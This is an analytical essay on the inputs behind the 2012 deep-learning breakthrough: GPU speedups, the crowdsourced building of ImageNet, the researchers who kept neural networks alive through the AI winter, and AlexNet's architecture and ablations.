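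Raina and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their CPU used one of the fastest libraries available. Their largest speed-ups arose partly because the CPU slowed down more than the GPU as networks grew. When the number of weights rose about ninefold, from 4 million to 37 million, training took 7.5 times as long on the GPU and 31 times as long on the CPU. Allowing for all this, a reasonable estimate is that GPUs after 2007 were 10 to 70 times as fast as CPUs, with the upper end for large networks. Understanding AI wrote that AlexNet's cards were "hundreds of times faster" than a CPU, which looks too high, since Cireşan's group measured a speed-up of at most a little over 60 times with cards that included the same model.

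The network that set the digit-reading record in 2010 with plain backpropagation had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. Without the fortyfold speedup from graphics chips, training would have taken more than six months. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, only four fewer than the previous record-holder, which had used more complicated methods.

Faster training also allowed more experiments. Cireşan's group trained the same network design 100 times on photographs of toys, starting from different random weights each time, to see how much the results varied. At the speeds they report, that took roughly twelve days of GPU time. On a CPU 60 times slower, it would have taken about two years.

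### Contests before AlexNet

The Lugano group was winning contests with GPU-trained networks before AlexNet. At a traffic-sign contest in San Jose in 2011, its system got 0.56 percent of the signs wrong, according to Schmidhuber. Human test subjects made twice as many errors, the next-best neural network three times as many, and the best system of any other kind six times as many. In 2012 the group won two contests on medical and biological images, one for tracing the outlines of nerve cells and the other for finding dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, counts eight contest wins since 2009, some from before the group had convolutional networks on GPUs.

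These are the group's own accounts, but the traffic-sign result is hard to dismiss because other entrants took the same test. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) describes a version of the system that averages the answers of 25 networks. Together they took 37 hours to train on four GPUs.

The same work includes a much larger task, recognising 3,755 Chinese characters from about 940,000 training images. Training a network for it took a few days with GPUs and would have taken more than a year without them. The error rate was 6.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best earlier method. Large labelled collections therefore existed in narrow fields by 2011, and neural networks did well on them. However, the characters and traffic signs were neatly cropped images that the group reduced to 48 × 48 pixels, and recognising them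 is much easier than recognising any object in an ordinary photograph.

### How large the unused stock was

Graphics chips gave neural networks almost no speedup before 2004. They ran at perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times the speed of a well-programmed CPU in 2005 and 2006, and 10 to 70 times from 2007 on. If ordinary processors became a thousand times faster in thirty years, they sped up tenfold per decade. Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network implies a similar rate. At that rate, ordinary processors would have needed ten to eighteen years to match the speedup that CUDA made available almost at once.

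Cireşan and colleagues give a much faster rate of improvement for ordinary computers, with a PC processor of 2011 more than 60,000 times as fast as one of 1991. Their figure may be higher because they count all the cores of the newer chip. By that figure, the GPU's advantage equaled only four to eight years of progress in ordinary processors. By either estimate the gain was large, and the chips were already in homes and offices. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that the graphics card in a typical new desktop computer had over a hundred cores.

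On the second test, however, the stock was not idle for long. The experiments of 2009 came about two years after the first version of CUDA. Researchers must have spent some of that time learning the system and writing the code, since Krizhevsky could find no other published program for the type of convolution he needed. A few researchers were clearly waiting for faster hardware and adopted it promptly, which supports the weak claim.

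Most other computer-vision researchers waited longer and did not use GPUs until 2012, five years after CUDA and eight years after Oh and Jung. The neural-network winter had begun in the mid-1990s, so even counting from 2004, programmable graphics chips existed for less than half of it. The chips cannot explain why neural networks were still out of favour in 2000, or show that computing power for them was accumulating then.

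Ordinary processors improved throughout the winter, and neural-network researchers used at least part of that improvement. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights in 1998, while several deep belief networks published from 2006 to 2008 had between 1.6 and 3.8 million, which a CPU could still handle easily. The comparison is rough, because a convolutional network uses each weight many times, but it suggests that networks were growing before GPUs arrived.

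Rich organisations had an alternative to GPUs. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections in three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total, as Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) report in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. A year later, according to Hooker, another group performed the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores. GPUs therefore mainly put this computing power within reach of a university laboratory.

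Fast chips alone did not make neural networks the best method. In 2009 Krizhevsky already had the GPU, the programming skill and the basic design. His network trained in about 20 minutes on 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes and recognised 58 percent of the test images, but his best result with other methods was about 65 percent. The network had only one layer of convolution, so adding more was an obvious next step.

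Two years later, Cireşan's group tried much deeper networks on CIFAR-10, which appears to be the same collection, and got 19.5 percent of the test images wrong. Shifting the training images contributed more to that result than extra computing power did. With 100 filters per layer, shifts of up to 5 percent reduced the error from 28.9 to 20.3 percent. Tripling the filters made training almost five times slower and reduced the error only to 19.5 percent, and using 400 filters brought no further improvement.

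These results bear on the third test, which concerns when a stock runs out. A laboratory could move its training from CPUs to GPUs only once, and after that it had to wait for better cards. Replacing the GTX 285 with the GTX 480 made the Lugano group's program two to three times faster. Any faster growth in computing power required more cards for each network, and networks large enough to need them also needed far more than the 50,000 labelled training images in CIFAR-10.

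## ImageNet: photographs from the web and paid labelling

By 2009 the web held billions of photographs, but very few had labels that a training program could use. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of millions of these photographs with labels added. Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, late in the neural-network winter. According to Understanding AI, her team gave neural networks almost no thought.

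### What existed in 2007

Digital cameras and the internet supplied the pictures. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) dates the explosion in digital images to the early 2000s. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the collection, cites estimates of more than 3 billion photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and even more in Google's image search. People took and shared these pictures for their own reasons, so the supply would have kept growing even if computer vision research had stopped.

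ImageNet's list of things to look for came from WordNet, an English dictionary arranged by meaning. The Princeton psychologist George Miller began it in 1985 to study how the mind stores words. He thought that people remember words in a network of related meanings. Later experiments supported him by showing that people recall "house" faster if they have just seen "dwelling" (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton*). By 2007 WordNet contained more than 145,000 words and was nearly complete. Li learned about it from the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on it for twenty years and had the office next to hers.

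The labour came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon launched the service in 2005, initially to label the products on its own website, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Customers posted small tasks, such as tagging a photograph, and workers around the world did them for a few cents each. At its peak the service had more than 500,000 workers.

Building an accurate dataset from web photographs and a dictionary also required people to check the pictures. In 2008 Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures found by sending every word in WordNet to image search engines. They shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and did not have anyone check them. Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25 percent of the pictures in a typical category were correct.

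### How the team built ImageNet

WordNet groups nouns with the same meaning into about 80,000 sets and arranges the sets from general to specific, for example from canine to dog to working dog to husky. Deng and colleagues used these sets as ImageNet's categories. This avoided two problems with an earlier collection from an online game where two players tried to type the same word for a picture. In that collection "bank" could mean a riverside or a business, and players in a hurry tended to type general words such as "bird" rather than "sparrow".

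The team searched for candidate images by sending each category's synonyms to several search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the team ran more queries that added words from parent categories, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". It then repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category, of which perhaps one in ten was correct.

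Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a set of candidate pictures with the category's definition and marked the ones that contained the object. Some workers made mistakes or ignored the instructions. Some categories were also hard to judge, and six people asked to pick out Burmese cats disagreed about which pictures showed one. The team therefore collected several votes on each picture. For every category, at least ten people voted on a random sample, and the team used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to show the object given any combination of votes.

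| Votes so far | Chance that it shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Workers voted on each remaining picture until the estimate passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough for the category "cat", but "Burmese cat" would need more than three. The team could therefore buy fewer votes for easy categories than for hard ones.

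To check the result, a separate group of people inspected the pictures in 80 randomly chosen categories, from very general to very specific, and found 99.7 percent of them correct. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported the same accuracy after finding five errors in 1,500 test pictures from the contest. Neither check measured how many good pictures the voters had rejected, but the team had so many candidates that it could do without some of them.

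### The 19-year estimate

Li had first planned to hire dozens of Princeton undergraduates. She and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that selecting and labelling the images would take more than 18 years, according to Understanding AI. Li and Deng (2017) show a calculation of this kind in *Where have we been?*, the slides of a talk on the project's history. It assumes 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people checking every candidate, and a speed of two images per second:

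40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years.

These are years of one person working day and night, about 167,000 hours in total. The slide also assumes that 100 to 1,000 people would share the work, so the project's length depended on how many people the team could hire. Thirty students working ten hours a week for thirty weeks a year would need more than 18 years, while a thousand full-time employees could finish in about a month. A large company could therefore have built such a collection before Mechanical Turk existed if it had thought the result worth the wages.

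The team also considered having software choose the pictures with human help, but rejected the idea because the collection could then be only as good as the best algorithms of the time.

Mechanical Turk solved the hiring problem. About 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010, and Understanding AI reports that the job took two years. According to History of Data Science's *ImageNet*, the collection had no images in July 2008, three million by December and more than 11 million by April 2010.

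It was still expensive for a university laboratory. Li later wrote that her group spent those two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". The 2009 paper acknowledges grants from Google, Microsoft, Intel, Yahoo and the US National Science Foundation. Neural networks were out of favour, but there was money for other work on machine vision, some of it from companies that had grown with the web.

### ImageNet and earlier collections

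As a doctoral student, Li had built Caltech 101, one of the first standard collections for recognising many kinds of object, checking the pictures herself over a few months. PASCAL VOC, a European collection with a yearly contest, was the closest model for ImageNet's contest, which used a subset of 1,000 categories.

| Collection | Images | Categories | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 9,000 | 101 | 90 |
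| PASCAL VOC, 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | 990 |
| ImageNet, as first published in 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 | 610 |
| ImageNet contest, 2010 | 1.46 million | 1,000 | 1,460 |
| ImageNet, final size | 14.2 million | 21,841 | 650 |

The final collection had about 700 times as many images as PASCAL VOC but fell well short of the 50 million that Deng and colleagues had hoped to reach within two years.

The last column shows that ImageNet had no more images per category than PASCAL VOC, and even the contest subset had only about 50% more. Nearly all of the increase in images came from having more categories. The extra categories probably helped neural networks more than their rivals. The winning system of 2011 described each picture with features that its designers had chosen, then trained a separate classifier for each category. Adding categories gives such a system more classifiers to train but does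 not improve its features. A convolutional network learns its filters from all the images, so photographs of boats can improve the filters it uses to recognise dogs.

### Doubts and two disappointing contests

Li met scepticism from the start. A few months into the project, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far". Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images. Others thought the work beneath them. Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting data would be intellectually interesting.

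The 2009 paper reported experiments on 16 kinds of mammal to address the first doubt. None of the experiments used a neural network. One method classified a new picture using the labels of the stored pictures most similar to it, and it did better with checked pictures than with raw search results. A second method, which compared small details in full-size pictures, improved substantially when it used all the images in a category instead of only 100. But even with 100 it beat the first method using the whole collection, so in this test the choice of method and the detail in the pictures mattered more than the number of pictures.

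The conference assigned the paper to a poster session, where researchers discuss their work with people who stop by. To attract more interest, Li's group started the contest in 2010. Eleven teams took part. The winner, a support vector machine from NEC and two American universities, had a top-5 error of 28.2 percent. In 2011 only four teams entered, and another support vector machine, from Xerox, won with an error of 25.8 percent.

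The improvement of 2.4 percentage points is approximate, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests. Xerox's error had fallen further, from 33.6 percent the year before, so some teams were learning to use the data. But Li saw only small gains from "well-worn algorithms" and began to wonder whether the critics had been right. They had a good case until a neural network achieved an error of 16.4 percent in 2012.

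### Why the labelled images were not a stored stock

The photographs, WordNet and Mechanical Turk all meet the first test for an overhang, which is whether an input grew for reasons outside AI. The labelled collection does not, because AI researchers designed it for computer vision and paid for it with research money. The web could have accumulated photographs for another decade without producing anything like it.

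There was also little time for a long build-up. Everything the project needed was available by about 2005, when Amazon launched Mechanical Turk. Li began two years later and published the first version in 2009, and a neural network won the contest in 2012. For about four of the seven years between the first opportunity and the breakthrough, the labelled images did not exist. In the other three, the last years of the neural-network winter, researchers used the images with support vector machines but not with neural networks.

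ImageNet was a deliberate project, so it could easily have been built at a different time. If Li had taken her mentor's advice, the revival in computer vision might have come later. It is hard to say how much later, because other groups were also building larger image collections. The SUN collection had about 131,000 images in 2010, more than six times as many as PASCAL VOC but only about a hundredth as many as ImageNet.

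### "Datasets Over Algorithms"

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, has argued that in AI the necessary datasets generally arrive later than the algorithms. His short 2016 essay for Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, counts how many years each of six well-known advances came after its main algorithm and after its main dataset.

| Advance | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
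|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

He suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often already exist in the literature but lack a large, high-quality dataset. If so, putting datasets first might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. He also notes that work on algorithms has historically brought more attention, funding and career rewards. This is consistent with Russakovsky's remark about prestige, and is one reason datasets might keep arriving late.

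Wissner-Gross used only six cases and chose them because they succeeded. A fair test would also include datasets that were not followed by a breakthrough. Li and Deng list nineteen collections of images and video published between 1996 and 2008, none of which transformed computer vision within three years. Counting them would weaken the impression that a good dataset soon brings a breakthrough.

The essay's dating method also widens the gap. It dates an algorithm by its first version, even if the winning system used a much-altered variant, but it can date a dataset by its latest update. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old because convolutional networks date from 1989, although Russakovsky and colleagues describe an improved design with additional kinds of layer. Watson's documents, from Wikipedia and similar sources, count as one year old because they were updated the year before.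 Dating both algorithms and datasets by their latest version would make most of the algorithms nearly new.

Some of the choices are also doubtful. The essay credits the 1994 system with human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but its dataset consisted of newspaper articles and other texts read aloud. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching through possible moves, so the lack of a collection of grandmaster games is unlikely to have held it back.

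Even accurate dates would not show that a lack of data was what held back progress. The last input to arrive has the shortest gap before the breakthrough, and the essay leaves out computing power. AlexNet came three years after ImageNet, but only six years after Nvidia announced CUDA, so usable chips had arrived late too. Interest in a problem can also lead to both the dataset and the breakthrough. DeepMind's program came two years after researchers released a set of Atari games for testing such programs, but that short gap may mainly reflect how recently the field had taken up the problem.

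ImageNet fits poorly with the idea that data bring old algorithms back into use. In 2010 and 2011 contestants had both the images and a method published in 1989, but no team entered a deep neural network. The first team to enter one was Geoffrey Hinton's, from one of the few groups that had never stopped working on them.

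## The researchers who kept working on neural networks

Chips and photographs remain available even when nobody uses them for AI, but skill in training neural networks is lost without practice. Students learn much of this skill from their supervisors, so a field that stops recruiting loses it as people retire or change subject. If 10 percent of a field's experts leave each year and nobody replaces them, 100 experts become about 21 after fifteen years, roughly the length of the neural-network winter. If newcomers replace half of those who leave, about 46 remain. How much skill survived until 2012 therefore depends on how many people left and who paid to train new ones.

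### How much AI research shrank

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, has checked the usual story of AI winters against membership figures, textbooks and conference attendance. In that story, the first winter began in 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut its support for AI. That year, the US Congress also barred DARPA, the main American sponsor of AI, from funding work without a direct military purpose.

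But in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, the AI section of a large computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suspects that the cuts hurt mainly a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. The membership figures show that people were still entering the field, though not that funding held up.

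Haigh accepts the second winter but dates it differently from most accounts. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, since 1994. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, keeps the usual dates and ends this winter in the mid-1990s, when statistical learning was emerging from the laboratories. The disagreement is partly about the label, because many researchers who trained models on data no longer said they worked on AI. Haigh recounts that in 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

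The fall in conference attendance after 1986 also exaggerates the loss of researchers. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made a gross profit of about $1.7 million in 1987, and its accounts show that 58 percent came from tutorials and trade exhibits. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, attributes the high attendance of those years to the expert-systems boom. Many of the people who stopped coming when the boom ended were probably customers, salespeople and beginners.

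AAAI membership is no better as a measure. It was about 13,000 in 1990. A version of Wikipedia's *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* that seems to date from the late 2010s put it at just over 4,000. AI was booming again by then, so the low figure mostly shows that researchers had joined other organisations.

Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established staff left in large numbers. But the shortage of grants reduced the number of places for doctoral students and postdocs. A downturn therefore mainly reduces the number of newcomers at universities, and it affects the supply of experts years later.

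### Neural networks lose favour at NIPS

All these figures are for AI as a whole. The best-known evidence about neural networks comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), which began in 1987. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that in 2000 the organisers pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines or Bayesian networks were more likely than average to be accepted.

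The remark doesn't show how large the effect was or prove that reviewers were prejudiced, since the papers may have become weaker as ambitious researchers moved to other methods. But NIPS accepted only 198 of 717 submissions (28 percent) in 2003, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview*, so even a small handicap could keep a paper out. A doctoral student who needed publications had a good reason to choose another subject.

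Simard and colleagues at Microsoft showed that the networks were still competitive by reaching the lowest error rate they knew of on the handwritten digits used to test LeNet-5.

| Method | Distortion of the training images | Test digits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-layer network | None | 1.6% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | Shifts, rotations and skews | 1.1% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | Elastic | 0.7% |
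| Support vector machine | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

Elastic distortion imitates the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. The program gives every pixel a random displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and redraws the digit. With simpler distortions, the convolutional network only equalled the support vector machine, and no support vector machine in the comparison was trained on elastic distortions. The results support the decision to keep working on neural networks, but they don't show that everyone else had chosen the wrong method.

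### What a skilled researcher could do

Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown in research on a belief that training a neural network took "arcane black magic". They thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because the programs were hard to write. Neurons near the edge of an image feed into fewer neurons in the next layer than those in the middle, and a program that collects gradients separately for each lower neuron has to handle these exceptions. They instead started from the upper layer, where every neuron has the same number of incoming connections, and had each one add its contribution to the gradients of the neurons below.

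Mistakes were also hard to notice, because a network with an error in its program often still learns something. To catch them, the researchers checked the gradients from backpropagation against those from the slower method of changing one weight at a time. Such know-how is easier to learn in a laboratory than from a paper that gives only the equations.

The same work suggests that faster computers reduced the skill needed. The team found that several refinements used by other researchers did not help, so it left them out, and it suspected that some had been necessary only because computers were slow. Its hardware was about 30 times faster than that of eight years earlier, which let the team make hundreds of passes through the training images.

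### Toronto, Bell Labs, Montreal and Lugano

The people who kept these skills alive mostly worked outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the traditional centres of AI. According to Haigh, much of the research took place in engineering schools under names such as pattern recognition, and some in psychology. This separation may have protected the research, since groups that had never depended on the expert-systems boom lost less when it ended.

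Geoffrey Hinton worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986, then moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987. Haigh writes that Hinton left partly because he objected to American computer scientists' role in the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Hinton told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that a fellowship from the institute was another reason. He stayed in Toronto except between 1998 and 2001, when he set up a neuroscience unit at University College London, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

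Yann LeCun spent a year as a postdoc with Hinton before joining Bell Labs in 1988. Yoshua Bengio worked on the Bell Labs cheque reader as a postdoc and later built a group in Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber led a group in Lugano.

The Bell Labs group did not last. Its owner, the telephone company AT&T, split up in 1996, the year US banks began using the cheque reader, and divided the laboratory between two companies. LeCun joined New York University in 2003, and by then Patrice Simard, another former member, was at Microsoft. The members took their skills with them, and some kept using them, as Simard's work at Microsoft shows. But they lost a large team with an industrial budget, its own specialised chips and a customer waiting for the product, and this was probably harder to rebuild.

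### CIFAR's programme of 2004

CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987 as part of its first programme, on AI and robotics. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They proposed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), an article written for CIFAR, lists LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the early members.

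The programme was small. *AI in Canada*, an undated website, puts its budget at about one million Canadian dollars a year. That figure is at best a rough guide, but if it is right, ten years of the programme cost about a quarter of what Google later paid for Hinton's company.

CIFAR also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. The programme for the August 2007 school included Hinton on an efficient way to train deep networks without labels, Bengio on deep network designs, and talks on biological vision (University of Toronto, *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, 2007). At 28 participants each, the eight schools up to 2012 would have taught only about 220 people. Sandusky counts more than 2,700 alumni over twenty years, so most of them probably attended after the breakthrough.

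Sandusky credits CIFAR with helping to change opinion about neural networks. The programme clearly brought scattered researchers together and gave students a way to enter the field. It is less certain that the revival depended on it. Hinton also had money from Canada's national research council, and the leading members already had university posts. Schmidhuber's group, which is not among the participants Sandusky names, was winning contests with GPU-trained networks by 2011. Without CIFAR, some of the skill would still have survived, though perhaps among fewer people who knew each other less well.

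### Where the expert-systems staff went

Many of the people who left AI after the boom had worked on expert systems. The best known of these systems configured orders for the computer maker DEC. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford so many specialists, and the market collapsed.

The four leading startups outlasted the boom. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and another buyer took over Inference Corporation a year later. Teknowledge spun off its government business, which Lockheed Martin later acquired, and the rest of Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp moved its software to personal computers and sold its assets in 2019.

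Many of the techniques continued under other names. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, as Senator describes, and business software of the 1990s used much the same idea, called "business logic". Google and Amazon used search and recommendation methods that AI researchers had first developed, and others applied AI to fraud detection. The main losses were probably the craft of interviewing human specialists and turning their answers into rules, and the programming tools built for Lisp machines. Neither would have helped much with neural networks, so few of the skills that mattered in 2012 were lost in the best-known part of the AI winter.

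More researchers stayed in speech recognition. Veterans of the teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for home computers. They were experts in training models on large collections of recordings and text. They used statistical methods other than neural networks, but much of their knowledge would also be useful to someone building a neural network for speech.

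### Competition for a small group

After AlexNet, neural network skills that had done little for a researcher's career became very valuable. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever formed a company solely so that a buyer would hire them by acquiring it. Understanding AI reports that Google bought it within months for $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each of them. Hinton worked at Google for the next decade while keeping his post in Toronto. Sutskever stayed a few years and then helped found OpenAI.

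Other members of the CIFAR programme went to companies. Salakhutdinov became director of AI research at Apple, Welling a vice president at Qualcomm, and Sebastian Seung head of research at Samsung. The magazine Toronto Life dates the group's rise to Google's very large network of 2012, which learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. The project had used Google's processing power, but Google still recruited Hinton the following year.

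Companies also competed for people with much less experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides on a new AI institute that opened in Toronto in 2017, Hinton cited a New York Times report that new PhDs in deep learning were getting $300,000 to $500,000 in industry. He proposed that the institute pay extra stipends to attract and keep researchers, and that it support many more graduate students.

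High pay five years after AlexNet suggests that the shortage had lasted. Doctoral students who started after the contest would only have been finishing around then. Attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by an average of 21 percent a year between 2011 and 2018, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, fast enough to double in a little over three and a half years. Attendance also includes beginners and recruiters, so the number of experienced researchers may have grown more slowly.

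### Was expertise a stock or a shortage?

The remaining experts were an overhang only in a limited sense. They improved their methods and taught students throughout the winter, but most people working on vision and speech did not use their knowledge. Some of the funding came from outside AI, because CIFAR and the psychologists and neuroscientists who took part were interested in the brain. But unlike the supply of graphics chips, this group did not grow large while AI researchers were focused on other things.

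A small group was enough to show that neural networks worked. Three people produced AlexNet. According to Cade Metz's account, which Haigh quotes, Hinton and two graduate students needed only months in 2009 to match a Microsoft speech system that had taken more than a decade to develop. Researchers who already knew how to train other models did not need a new doctorate to use neural networks, and published recipes and faster computers made the methods easier to learn. The shortage of experts therefore probably slowed the spread of neural networks without stopping it.

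Expertise may also have been the limiting input just before the breakthrough. That would help explain why no team entered a deep neural network in the first two ImageNet contests, although the other inputs were available. The Lugano group had the necessary skill and chips but was working on much smaller images. If more researchers had been trained in neural networks, someone might well have tried a deep network on ImageNet a year or two earlier.

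## AlexNet and computer vision, 2012 to 2015

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the third ImageNet contest with the network now called AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. The size of this improvement is unusually clear because all the teams received the same 1.2 million training images and the organisers scored the entries on test images whose labels they kept secret.

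### AlexNet's eight layers

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue, describes a network with eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional. The last three are fully connected, which means that each of their neurons receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

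Each filter in the first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer's 96 filters have 34,848 in total. The table gives the same calculation for every layer, leaving out the added constants.

| Layer | Design | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 290,400 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 186,624 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 64,896 | 885,000 |
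| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 64,896 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 43,264 | 442,000 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | Fully connected | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

AlexNet has about 61 million weights. Its convolutional layers contain nearly 99 percent of the neurons but only about 4 percent of the weights, because they reuse the same weights across the image.

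Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, with about 90 passes through the images. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of each layer's filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Filters in the second layer, for example, received output from only the 48 of 96 first-layer filters on their own card. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate, and that their results should improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

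### What each technique contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked four unusual features of AlexNet's design by importance and put rectified linear units first. They compared these units with tanh, a squashing function much like the sigmoid, in a four-layer network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The network with rectified linear units reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster. If that ratio held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of neuron, so rectified linear units partly made up for a lack of computing power.

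Two other techniques made up for a lack of images. The training program shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a random patch of 224 × 224, and sometimes flipped it left to right. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, each photograph could produce 2,048 training examples, although most were nearly identical. Dropout switched off half the neurons at random in the first two fully connected layers, which hold almost 90 percent of the weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. When either technique was left out, the network fitted the peculiarities of the training images too closely, but the paper gives no error rates for either case.

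It does give figures for several other features. Top-1 error in the table is the share of images for which a system's first guess is wrong.

| Feature removed | Rise in top-1 error (points) | Rise in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second card, with half as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation, which weakens a neuron's signal when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
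| Overlap between the blocks in pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random changes to the colours of training images | over 1 | not given |
| One of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |

The last row of the table is the best evidence that depth mattered. Removing one convolutional layer hurt performance more than any other change listed, even though no convolutional layer holds more than about 1.5 percent of the weights.

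The second graphics card, response normalisation and overlapping pooling together reduced top-5 error by 2.7 percentage points. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 percent, so without any of the three its error would probably have been about 21 percent, still five points better than the runner-up. This estimate is rough because the effects may not add up exactly, but it suggests that none of the three was necessary to win.

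AlexNet also did not use two techniques that accounts of the revival usually mention. The team used no layer-wise pretraining, though it expected pretraining to help, and it drew every layer's starting weights from the same distribution, without the adjustment that Glorot and Bengio had proposed. That leaves rectified linear units and dropout as the recent ideas that may have been essential.

### Why both 15.3 and 16.4 percent appear

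ImageNet's published 2012 results list two entries from the Toronto team, which called itself SuperVision. The entry with an error of 16.4 percent used only the training images the contest supplied. It averaged the predictions of five networks, each much like the one described above.

The entry with 15.3 percent also used the full ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The team trained two networks with a sixth convolutional layer on this collection, then adjusted them to the contest's 1,000 categories. Averaging their predictions with those of the original five networks produced the lower error. One of the new networks alone had an error of 16.6 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a single ordinary AlexNet. More than twelve times as many images and an extra layer lowered a single network's error by only 1.6 points.

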